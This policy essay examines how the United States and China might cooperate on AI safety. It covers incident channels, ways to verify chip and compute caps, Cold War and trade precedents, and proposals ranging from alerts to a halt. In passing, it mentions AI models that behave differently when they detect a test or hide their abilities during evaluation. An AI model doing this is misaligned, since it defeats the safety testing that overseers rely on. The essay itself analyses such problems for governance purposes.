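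Some useful technical work needs no treaty. Chan suggests "selective sharing", which would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and expand as the two sides gained experience. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposes exchanges on how to measure the risk of losing control and how to test models that may behave differently when they detect a test. He also mentions sandboxes, the sealed computing environments in which developers test a model. Sandboxes are a good place to start because better ones protect everyone and reveal little about how to build a stronger model.

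Sheehan hoped the November meeting would make the dialogue regular and give the two sides a way to discuss cross-border incidents. Chan thought both were feasible.

Sceptics can point to Geneva, where the talks ended after one round. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told the same Brookings event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He preferred to discuss standards and principles. But the governments have already produced principles, and both can endorse "human control" without changing what they plan to build. The dialogue could do harm if officials cited it as a reason to refuse real limits.

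The Cold War offers some support to each camp. The hotline between Washington and Moscow limited no weapons, and the first treaty restricting long-range missiles came nine years later. Contact didn't prevent an arms race in the meantime, but it did give the two governments practised ways of talking. Anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development will doubt that governments can wait nine years for limits on it.

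Contact alone can do a lot to defuse a misread military incident, because the danger comes from a misunderstanding that an explanation can remove. It does much less about loss of control of AI. A Chinese official who learned that an American laboratory had skipped its safety tests would be no safer unless the two governments had agreed on tests that the laboratory had to run, which they have not done.

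## How each side could check the other's compliance

If Washington and Beijing agreed on tests that AI laboratories must run, each would want evidence that the other's laboratories had run them, since a government that expects its rival to cheat unnoticed has little reason to hold back. The kind of evidence each side needs depends on what the other has promised to do.

| Promise | What the other side would have to establish |
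|---|---|
| A cap on the size of training runs | How many AI chips the country has, what they are computing, and that few are hidden |
| Safety tests before release | That the company deploys the same model it tested, and that nobody rigged the test |
| A pause on automated AI research | What AI agents inside the laboratories are working on |
| Limits on military use | What the software in drones, missiles and command posts can do without a human |

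In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, such as caps, tests and a research pause, but could after about five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, they rated verification as very limited today and still limited after five years. An army could change a drone's software as soon as the inspector left, and no army wants a rival to study its weapons closely.

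A research pause would be harder to check than a cap. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but an AI agent doing research is a trained model answering prompts, much like a customer-service chatbot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that inspectors can monitor a model's use only if they know about every copy, and suggests confining the weights to a few heavily guarded sites. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the ability to halt AI development, before deciding whether to use it.

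### Counting chips from the factory

A chip register requires counting chips at the factory and reporting every later sale or move. Inspectors would record each chip as it left the production line, follow it through packaging and confirm that it reached a declared data centre. The register would then show who owns each chip and where it should be. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the chips and most data centres contain none of them.

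The register would need Taiwan's help because of TSMC, but Beijing would probably object to any treaty that treated Taiwan as a country. Inspectors would also have to visit Chinese foundries such as SMIC.

The register would be weakest on chips that companies bought before it existed. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think further research could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those probably include smuggled chips.

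### Satellites and electricity

Analysts can find large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building that small. The coolers for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

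A government could stay below this limit through distributed training, in which each site trains its own copy of a model and the sites exchange updates only occasionally. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes data centres with more than 100,000 H100s as hard to hide. But Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide groups of 5,000 H100s, with each group drawing about 6 megawatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, frontier training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

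But splitting up a training run does not reduce the electricity it needs. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even 16 H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. They also run day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing electricity at perhaps 4,000 sites, the power company compared the electricity entering each part of the network with the amount its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

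A careful cheater would hide the chips at sites that already use a lot of electricity. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to conceal 16 chips each. A training run of 10²⁶ operations within two years would need about 131 such sites, so a random visit would have roughly a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one. About 5,300 visits over the two years would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 sites, and the same chance of catching it would require about 24,000 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that American workplace-safety inspectors make.

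These figures assume that inspectors find the chips every time they visit a site with hidden chips, and that the meter readings are accurate. The second assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for private cheats on its own grid. If the Chinese state ran the secret project, it could falsify the readings or use a generator off the grid, and American inspectors would need their own meters.

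### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could pick chips at random from the register and check that they are present. If 5% of the registered chips were missing, checking 60 would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. Cameras would then record anyone removing chips between visits. Inspectors could do all this with existing technology if they had access to the chips.

Inspectors can count the chips at sites a country declares, but even an accurate count does not show what the chips are computing. For undeclared sites, several proposals include challenge inspections, in which one side names a suspicious place and the other has to open it at short notice. The host could delay entry while workers moved the chips, although a large data centre takes longer to empty than a shipping container.

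### Recording what chips compute

One way to check for a forbidden run is to account for how a data centre's chips are used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If inspectors can confirm permitted uses for 230,000 of them, at most 10,000 remain for a forbidden run. Inspectors would confirm an entry in the operator's log by rerunning a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results.

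An operator could forge the log, so the record has to come from a device the operator cannot alter. Some AI chips already have security features that can attest to which program they ran, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these would withstand a determined state that had physical possession of the chips. New monitoring circuits inside chips would be hard to trust because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese officials could not rule out that a monitoring circuit from Nvidia was also a spying device, and American officials would have the same worry about one from Huawei. Harack and colleagues therefore prefer recorders on the network cables outside the chip. These can use older, simpler electronics that the two governments make or inspect together.

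A power meter on the data centre's supply reveals less but is easier to trust. In large training runs the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls at the same rate. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Each site would still produce about three false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine many readings.

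Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was to make the amount of work vary greatly from step to step. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training this way took about two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. The power readings were simulated, so nobody knows how well the detector would work on a real data centre. The detector would not help check a pause on automated research, because agents doing research do not produce the training rhythm.

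Inspectors could limit the chips' connections instead of watching the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside, which are fast enough to send text answers to customers but not to join a large training run. Distributed training weakens this method too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research that cut the bandwidth such training needs about a hundredfold.

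### Location checks

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

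The chip signs each reply with a secret digital key. If the owner extracts the key, another device can answer from Singapore in the chip's place. The Chip Security Act aims to catch smugglers, and a method good enough for that might not stop a government that can take chips apart in its own laboratories.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A secret project involves people who could reveal it. Repairs at the 131 hidden sites in Parshall's example would keep one or two technicians busy full time, and electricians and internet providers might notice unusual equipment. A treaty could protect people who report violations and let inspectors interview researchers. Intelligence agencies could also gather evidence from intercepted messages, purchase records and agents' reports.

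Interviews are quick to arrange, but Harack and colleagues think evidence from people is too unreliable to support an agreement by itself. Witnesses can lie or stay silent out of fear, a serious problem in a country that punishes dissent. An intelligence agency may know about a violation but be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its source, so the accused government can deny it.

### Which methods are ready

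Most of the estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart. The estimate for network recorders comes from Harack and colleagues, who add that the cost and difficulty of using the recorders on a large scale are still unclear.

| Method | Time needed once serious work begins |
|---|---|
| On-site counts, cameras, interviews, intelligence | Usable now |
| Satellite searches | Usable now for sites above about 10 megawatts |
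| Chip register | Less than a year |
| Network recorders outside the chip | Perhaps several months for a first version |
| Tamper-resistant devices added to existing chips | 1 to 3 years |
| Secure location checks built into chips | At least 2 years |
| New chips with stronger built-in monitoring | 2 to 5 years, including replacing older chips |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Possibly years of joint work |

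An agreement that had to start next year would rely mostly on inspectors visiting data centres, with less intrusive methods coming later. AI may speed up the design of those methods, but it could also help states cheat. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state which now assigns 1,000 people to breaking a security system might one day assign 100,000 AI systems to the task.

### How quickly hidden chips could break a cap

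If a country hid 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (about 40% of an H100's top speed), together they would perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would take about 58 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations and about 580 days to complete one of 10²⁷. Grok 3's training is estimated to have taken between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations.

Inspectors who visited once a year could miss the shorter run entirely. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and how often they visit depends partly on a country's breakout time, which is the time it would need to build a bomb.

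Better algorithms shorten the breakout time even if no one adds chips. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a given result takes a third as many operations as the year before. Parshall uses a slower rate of 1.5 times a year for a world in which a treaty also restricts research. The table shows how long 50,000 chips would need to match a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today, and how many hidden chips could do it in one year.

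| Years from now | Days needed, 3× a year | One-year stock, 3× a year | Days needed, 1.5× a year | One-year stock, 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 580 | 79,000 | 580 | 79,000 |
| 1 | 193 | 26,000 | 386 | 53,000 |
| 2 | 64 | 8,800 | 257 | 35,000 |
| 3 | 21 | 2,900 | 171 | 23,000 |

If the two governments wanted a year's warning, they could tolerate almost 80,000 hidden chips today but fewer than 3,000 in three years at the faster rate of algorithmic progress. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out well-concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. So a cap that inspectors could enforce at first might become unenforceable within two or three years, unless the governments also slowed research on algorithms or found most of the hidden chips early.

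If training methods improve quickly, a country that is cheating might finish sooner by waiting before it starts training. If efficiency tripled each year, a country with 50,000 chips would take 580 days if it started immediately, but about 517 days if it waited about six months for better methods and then trained for 11 months. An absence of suspicious activity in the first months would therefore be weak evidence that nobody was hiding chips.

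A stricter cap is also easier to break in secret. The draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 50,000 chips could complete in 14 hours. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. But a run just over the lower limit would do much less harm than one just over the higher limit, so the governments would have to decide which violations they most needed to catch.

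The danger also depends on how fast the honest side could respond. With a million declared chips of the same kind, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 29 days. Even if it discovered the cheating after a year, it could finish first if the agreement had left its chips in working order. A hidden stock is much more threatening if the agreement has required everyone else to destroy their chips.

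### Uranium, missiles and germs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. This is feasible because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, hard to make and radioactive. Inspectors weigh the material, seal containers and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares each of the agency's tools with possible methods for AI.

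Like bomb-grade uranium, AI chips are scarce, and even fewer places can make the best ones. But chips stored in a warehouse emit no radiation that inspectors could detect. And unlike the roughly 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium that the IAEA assumes a first bomb needs, a stock of chips becomes more powerful each year as algorithms improve.

The IAEA's worst failure was in Iraq, which worked secretly on a nuclear bomb at undeclared sites in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared facilities and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity. The draft treaty on superintelligence describes the same weakness in its own plan, since it would be difficult to show that no country has a secret project with undeclared chips.

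The 1987 American-Soviet missile treaty is a closer precedent for two rivals inspecting each other. Besides visiting bases, each side kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. Inspectors posted outside a chip factory could similarly count the chips leaving it without seeing how workers made them. Secretary of State George Shultz, whom Harack and colleagues quote, admitted there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but argued that the treaty's layers of checks were good enough.

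The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Defectors later described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

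Harack and colleagues explain that the great powers accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections partly because they did not think secret violations would seriously threaten them. They also thought biological weapons were less useful in war than chemical or nuclear ones. Governments that expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power would worry far more about secret violations. The chemical weapons ban is a better guide to what they would demand, since countries spent decades working out how to verify it before they agreed to it.

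Large training runs resemble the nuclear case as long as they need huge numbers of scarce chips. Small models and research on algorithms are closer to biology, where the same laboratory can do both permitted and forbidden work, and a few people can hide what they are doing.

### Inspection without giving away secrets

Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because drug companies feared for their trade secrets. AI companies have similar fears, since an inspector who reads a company's code to check a training run could take home the methods that give the company its lead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a scheme good enough to protect road traffic data might be useless for protecting state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

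Harack and colleagues propose letting computers do the checking in a neutral data centre that the two governments build and guard together:

1. Devices in an American or Chinese data centre record a digital fingerprint of each piece of work. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data are.
2. The other government selects some of the fingerprints for checking.
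3. The owner sends the matching code and data, encrypted, to the neutral centre.
4. The centre confirms that the fingerprints match, reruns the work or tests the model, and releases only a verdict.

The same process could show that a company had deployed the model it tested. The tests could also stay secret, so that developers could not prepare for them. But if a model can hide its abilities during a test, the centre would certify a misleading result even if it followed the process correctly.

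Each government would also have to trust the neutral centre's machines. Chinese officials might suspect a backdoor if the centre used Nvidia chips, as American officials might if it used Huawei's. Until such a centre exists, inspectors would need to see more, including sensitive code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who read this code could live on site for a time with limited contact with home, because the field moves fast and the secrets they learned might be out of date within months or a few years.

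Military secrecy is harder to protect. A register of every data centre could also be used to choose targets for the sabotage that some strategists recommend. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built into containers. Inspectors could examine and seal the containers before an army moved them to a secret location, and recorders inside would keep reporting. They also advise governments to keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can count the chips without entering a weapons laboratory. Exempting military sites would avoid these problems, but a government could then carry out a forbidden training run on a military base.

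## What would make cooperation last

Inspectors can discover that a government has broken an agreement, but no court can make the United States or China keep one. Agreements between rivals tend to survive when four things are true:

- Both governments keep gaining from the agreement after they sign it.
- Each can make the other pay for a breach.
- Powerful people in both countries support it.
- Quarrels about other matters don't spill over into it.

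The prisoner's dilemma from the formal models shows how the first two work together. Suppose the governments face the same payoffs every year: 6 each if both hold back, 8 for racing alone and 4.2 each if both race. A government that cheats gains 2 points in the first year, then loses 1.8 points in every later year because its rival races too. If δ is the chance that the contest continues for another year, holding back pays when

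6/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 4.2δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 0.53. If the rival takes two years to notice the cheating, δ must be at least 0.73.

This reasoning fails if one year of cheating could win the contest permanently, because the other side would have no later chance to punish it, so promises about accidents are easier to keep than promises about superintelligence.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972

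In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that some collided. A 1972 agreement required captains to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and avoid mock attacks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Officers from both navies met every year to discuss violations. The agreement did not limit ships or weapons. Naval staffs negotiated it in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

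The agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the Americans accused Soviet forces of repeatedly harassing the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the proper place to complain. The American delegation went to Moscow but skipped the lavish social events. In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers.

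Some incidents still happened, including the ramming of the USS *Caron* in 1988. The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues in a Wilson Center publication that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing it. That is fair, but reducing collisions was still worthwhile. Both navies benefited every day, their crews could see violations, and each navy could respond in kind.

The United States and China signed a similar but looser agreement on military safety at sea in 1998. After the fatal collision between a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane three years later, the two militaries suspended contacts for more than a year. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, conclude that the rules were adequate but that China sometimes chose to ignore them, because dangerous manoeuvres might discourage American surveillance near its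 coast. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had agreed to restraint partly because its own ships were increasingly doing the same kind of surveillance.

An AI incident channel could fail in the same way if one government found the other's fear of accidents useful. UNCLOS Debate's *Five reasons why INCSEA agreements with China would be a bad idea* points out that a navy-to-navy agreement doesn't cover the coast guard ships and fishing boats behind much of the harassment at sea. An AI channel between governments would have a similar gap, because private companies run most advanced AI.

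### The hacking pledge, 2015

By 2015 American officials had spent years accusing Chinese military hackers of stealing business secrets. Prosecutors had indicted five Chinese officers in 2014, and the *Washington Post* reported in August 2015 that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. In September Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its companies, though the pledge did not cover ordinary espionage.

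In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall had begun before the pledge, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces at the time, so the pledge can't account for the whole decline. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

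China had given up something useful, while the United States had promised to refrain from a kind of theft it said it didn't commit. China's main reward was avoiding sanctions, which was worth much less once Washington imposed tariffs in 2018, partly over technology theft. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if the United States asked Chinese companies to stop distilling American models and offered only a pause in new penalties.

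### The Phase One trade deal, 2020

In January 2020 China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at 2017 levels. The United States lowered some tariffs but kept most of them. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that China bought about 57% of the promised total and none of the extra $200 billion.

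The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but the targets were unrealistic even without it. Washington could have raised tariffs again under the deal's dispute procedure but didn't. Most of the tariffs were already in force, and new ones would also have hurt American buyers. China did better on some promises that suited it, such as opening its financial industry to foreign firms. The deal remained in force through bitter arguments over Covid and Hong Kong, but mostly as a formality.

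### Two leaders and their successors

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" their countries would never have a problem, Ng reports. Friendly leaders can overrule reluctant officials, which is how the AI dialogue began. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Chinese negotiators have to consider whether the next president would keep his promises.

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of voting senators. A president can make a political agreement without them, but the next president can drop it just as easily. In 2018, Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Obama had never submitted to the Senate as a treaty.

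The Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections makes a lasting agreement harder in some ways. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will be better placed to investigate any exchange of chips for farm purchases. Members of both parties want a harder line on China. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. But Democrats who want stricter AI safety rules could give an agreement support that it would not get from Trump's party alone. Republican losses in farming states also give Trump a reason to want more Chinese purchases, and therefore to keep relations calm.

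Xi faces no competitive election, so Beijing can make or abandon a promise more easily than Washington can. But he faces other domestic constraints. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its security. Letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres would be hard to reconcile with that.

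Chinese engineers would also have to cooperate. In September the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that, with everyone else racing, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". Liu also expressed particular distrust of Anthropic in the post, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. One researcher's views can't be taken as the industry's, but the post went viral.

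### The truce, Taiwan and chips

The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Analysts expect Trump and Xi to extend it at the G20 meeting in Miami in December, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Its rare-earth exports remained far below their level before the trade war escalated.

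Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told reporters that the Chinese had learned a lesson and "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once". Small steps make sense when neither government trusts the other, because each has little to lose if the other stops. But American officials may see this caution as cheating, especially after the Phase One trade deal.

The AI dialogue could continue if the truce lapsed, but trade officials handle both, so a tariff fight would leave them less time and goodwill for discussing AI safety.

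Taiwan is harder to separate from AI. China could suspend the AI dialogue, as it did the nuclear talks, if Trump approved the delayed arms package. If he withheld the weapons to protect the dialogue, critics in Congress could accuse him of trading Taiwan's defence for AI safety.

Negotiators can't keep chip controls entirely out of AI talks, because any limit on training also limits how chips are used. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the American lead depends on whether the Trump administration strengthens the controls or weakens them in exchange for a broader trade deal. Beijing has promised to retaliate against new controls.

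### Five proposals

Proposals for managing the rivalry range from exchanging information to stopping the most advanced research.

| Proposal | What the United States would do | What China would do | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and testing | Report serious accidents and share some test methods | The same | Define an urgent incident |
| Negotiated slowdown | Limit the speed of automated AI research | Accept similar limits | Put outside evaluators in American laboratories |
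| Halt | Stop the largest training runs and dangerous research | The same | Locate and count the chips |
| Plan A | Open its AI research to inspection and let others catch up | Open its research and move its chips to inspected sites | Regulate American companies, then invite China to match |
| American lead first | Tighten chip controls and protect its best models | Accept rules from a weaker position | Close gaps in the controls |

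**Incidents and testing.** The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The American think tank IFP wants them to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify later agreements. According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told a Brookings audience that the best near-term result might be "short of cooperation and more than sort of this unbridled competition".

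These measures meet the four conditions best, since they require little of either country and both gain from fewer false alarms. The main objection is that neither government would have to slow down. Similarly, the American and Soviet navies avoided collisions during the Cold War while still preparing to fight each other.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

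Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, then proposed three steps: giving evaluators employee-like access to laboratories, agreeing limits among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause but called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It supported coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

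Beijing objects to that combination. China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The complaint is self-interested but hard to answer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader eventually waits for the follower to catch up, whereas Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead. But the first two steps don't need China's consent, so they could begin while the governments argue about the last.

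The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous research. This would halt development until it could continue without catastrophic risks, but people could keep using today's safe AI applications.

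A halt offers the most protection if superintelligence is as dangerous as the halt's drafters fear. But it has no end date, and the governments could disagree for years about whether development had become safe. Meanwhile, better algorithms would make cheating easier. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) similarly argues against moving too slowly, noting that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026 and the Iran deal barely lasted two years.

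**Plan A.** The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tries to avoid that problem by planning for steady progress. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, move existing chips to inspected data centres and raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at roughly the level of the best human experts and use the resulting systems for safety research.

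China might agree because an enforced tie is better than losing. If the deal collapsed, the governments would destroy the data centres built under it, to make cheating less attractive and ensure that neither could race with far more compute than before. The inspection equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to a summary of Kokotajlo's interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

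The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. They expect inspectors to locate 98.5% of existing chips. The public ownership count described earlier could leave about 5% unaccounted for, though governments would have better records. The most serious doubts are political. A president would have to order the destruction of very valuable data centres, and each government would have to let the other watch its AI research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario leaves the hardest decisions, such as which training practices to ban, to a majority vote of nations weighted by bargaining power. A government that lost such a vote would have good reason to leave the agreement.

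Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the American-Soviet alliance of the Second World War, when officials coordinated constantly even while Soviet spies were stealing American atomic secrets. That alliance depended on a common enemy and fell apart soon after Germany's defeat. For the arrangement to last, both governments would have to fear uncontrolled AI about as much as the Allies feared Hitler, and keep fearing it for more than a decade.

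Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay promoted the idea of a decisive lead, argued that the United States should offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. Under this deal, China would accept safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Anthropic makes a related argument in a paper on two possible futures for 2028, saying that democracies must secure the lead and already have a substantial advantage in compute.

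The 2015 hacking pledge gives this view some support, since it followed a threat of sanctions. But the Soviet Union accepted the naval agreement as its forces were becoming more like America's, not when it was hopelessly behind. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that chip controls only postpone the day when China has very powerful AI. China also could not hold a victorious United States to the promises in this offer, which is the same problem that lies behind preventive attacks.

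### From alerts to binding limits

The proposals are easier to reconcile if the governments attempt them in order of how much trust they need:

1. **Make alerts dependable.** The governments settle what the September agreement left open, such as who answers and which incidents count. Each must fear a mistaken accusation more than the embarrassment of admitting an accident. The real test would be whether the channel kept working during a crisis over Taiwan.
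2. **Compare safety tests every year.** Specialists exchange methods and discuss incidents, as naval officers did after 1972. They must be able to learn something useful without revealing how to build a better model.
3. **Pass matching laws at home.** Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its companies first and then invite China to do the same. Congress would have to accept some loss of speed before China had promised anything in return. Chinese officials would have to enforce similar rules on companies that they also want to catch up.
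4. **Declare chips and test inspections.** The two governments exchange lists of large data centres and let inspectors visit a few. China must believe that the lists won't be used to tighten chip controls or choose targets. Washington could offer licensed chips for inspected sites, but only if inspectors could tell when someone moved them.
5. **Set binding limits.** These could cap training runs or restrict automated AI research, with agreed penalties and a date for review. Both leaders must believe that losing control of AI is a real danger, inspectors must catch cheating before it brings a decisive lead, and American law must bind the next president.

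Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, while the Oxford estimate is that reliable checks on what data centres compute would take about five years of serious effort. If both are roughly right, governments that finish each step before preparing the next will be too late. Governments would have to start building the inspection equipment while still arguing about alerts. Even then, the decision on binding limits could fall to the US president who takes office in January 2029.
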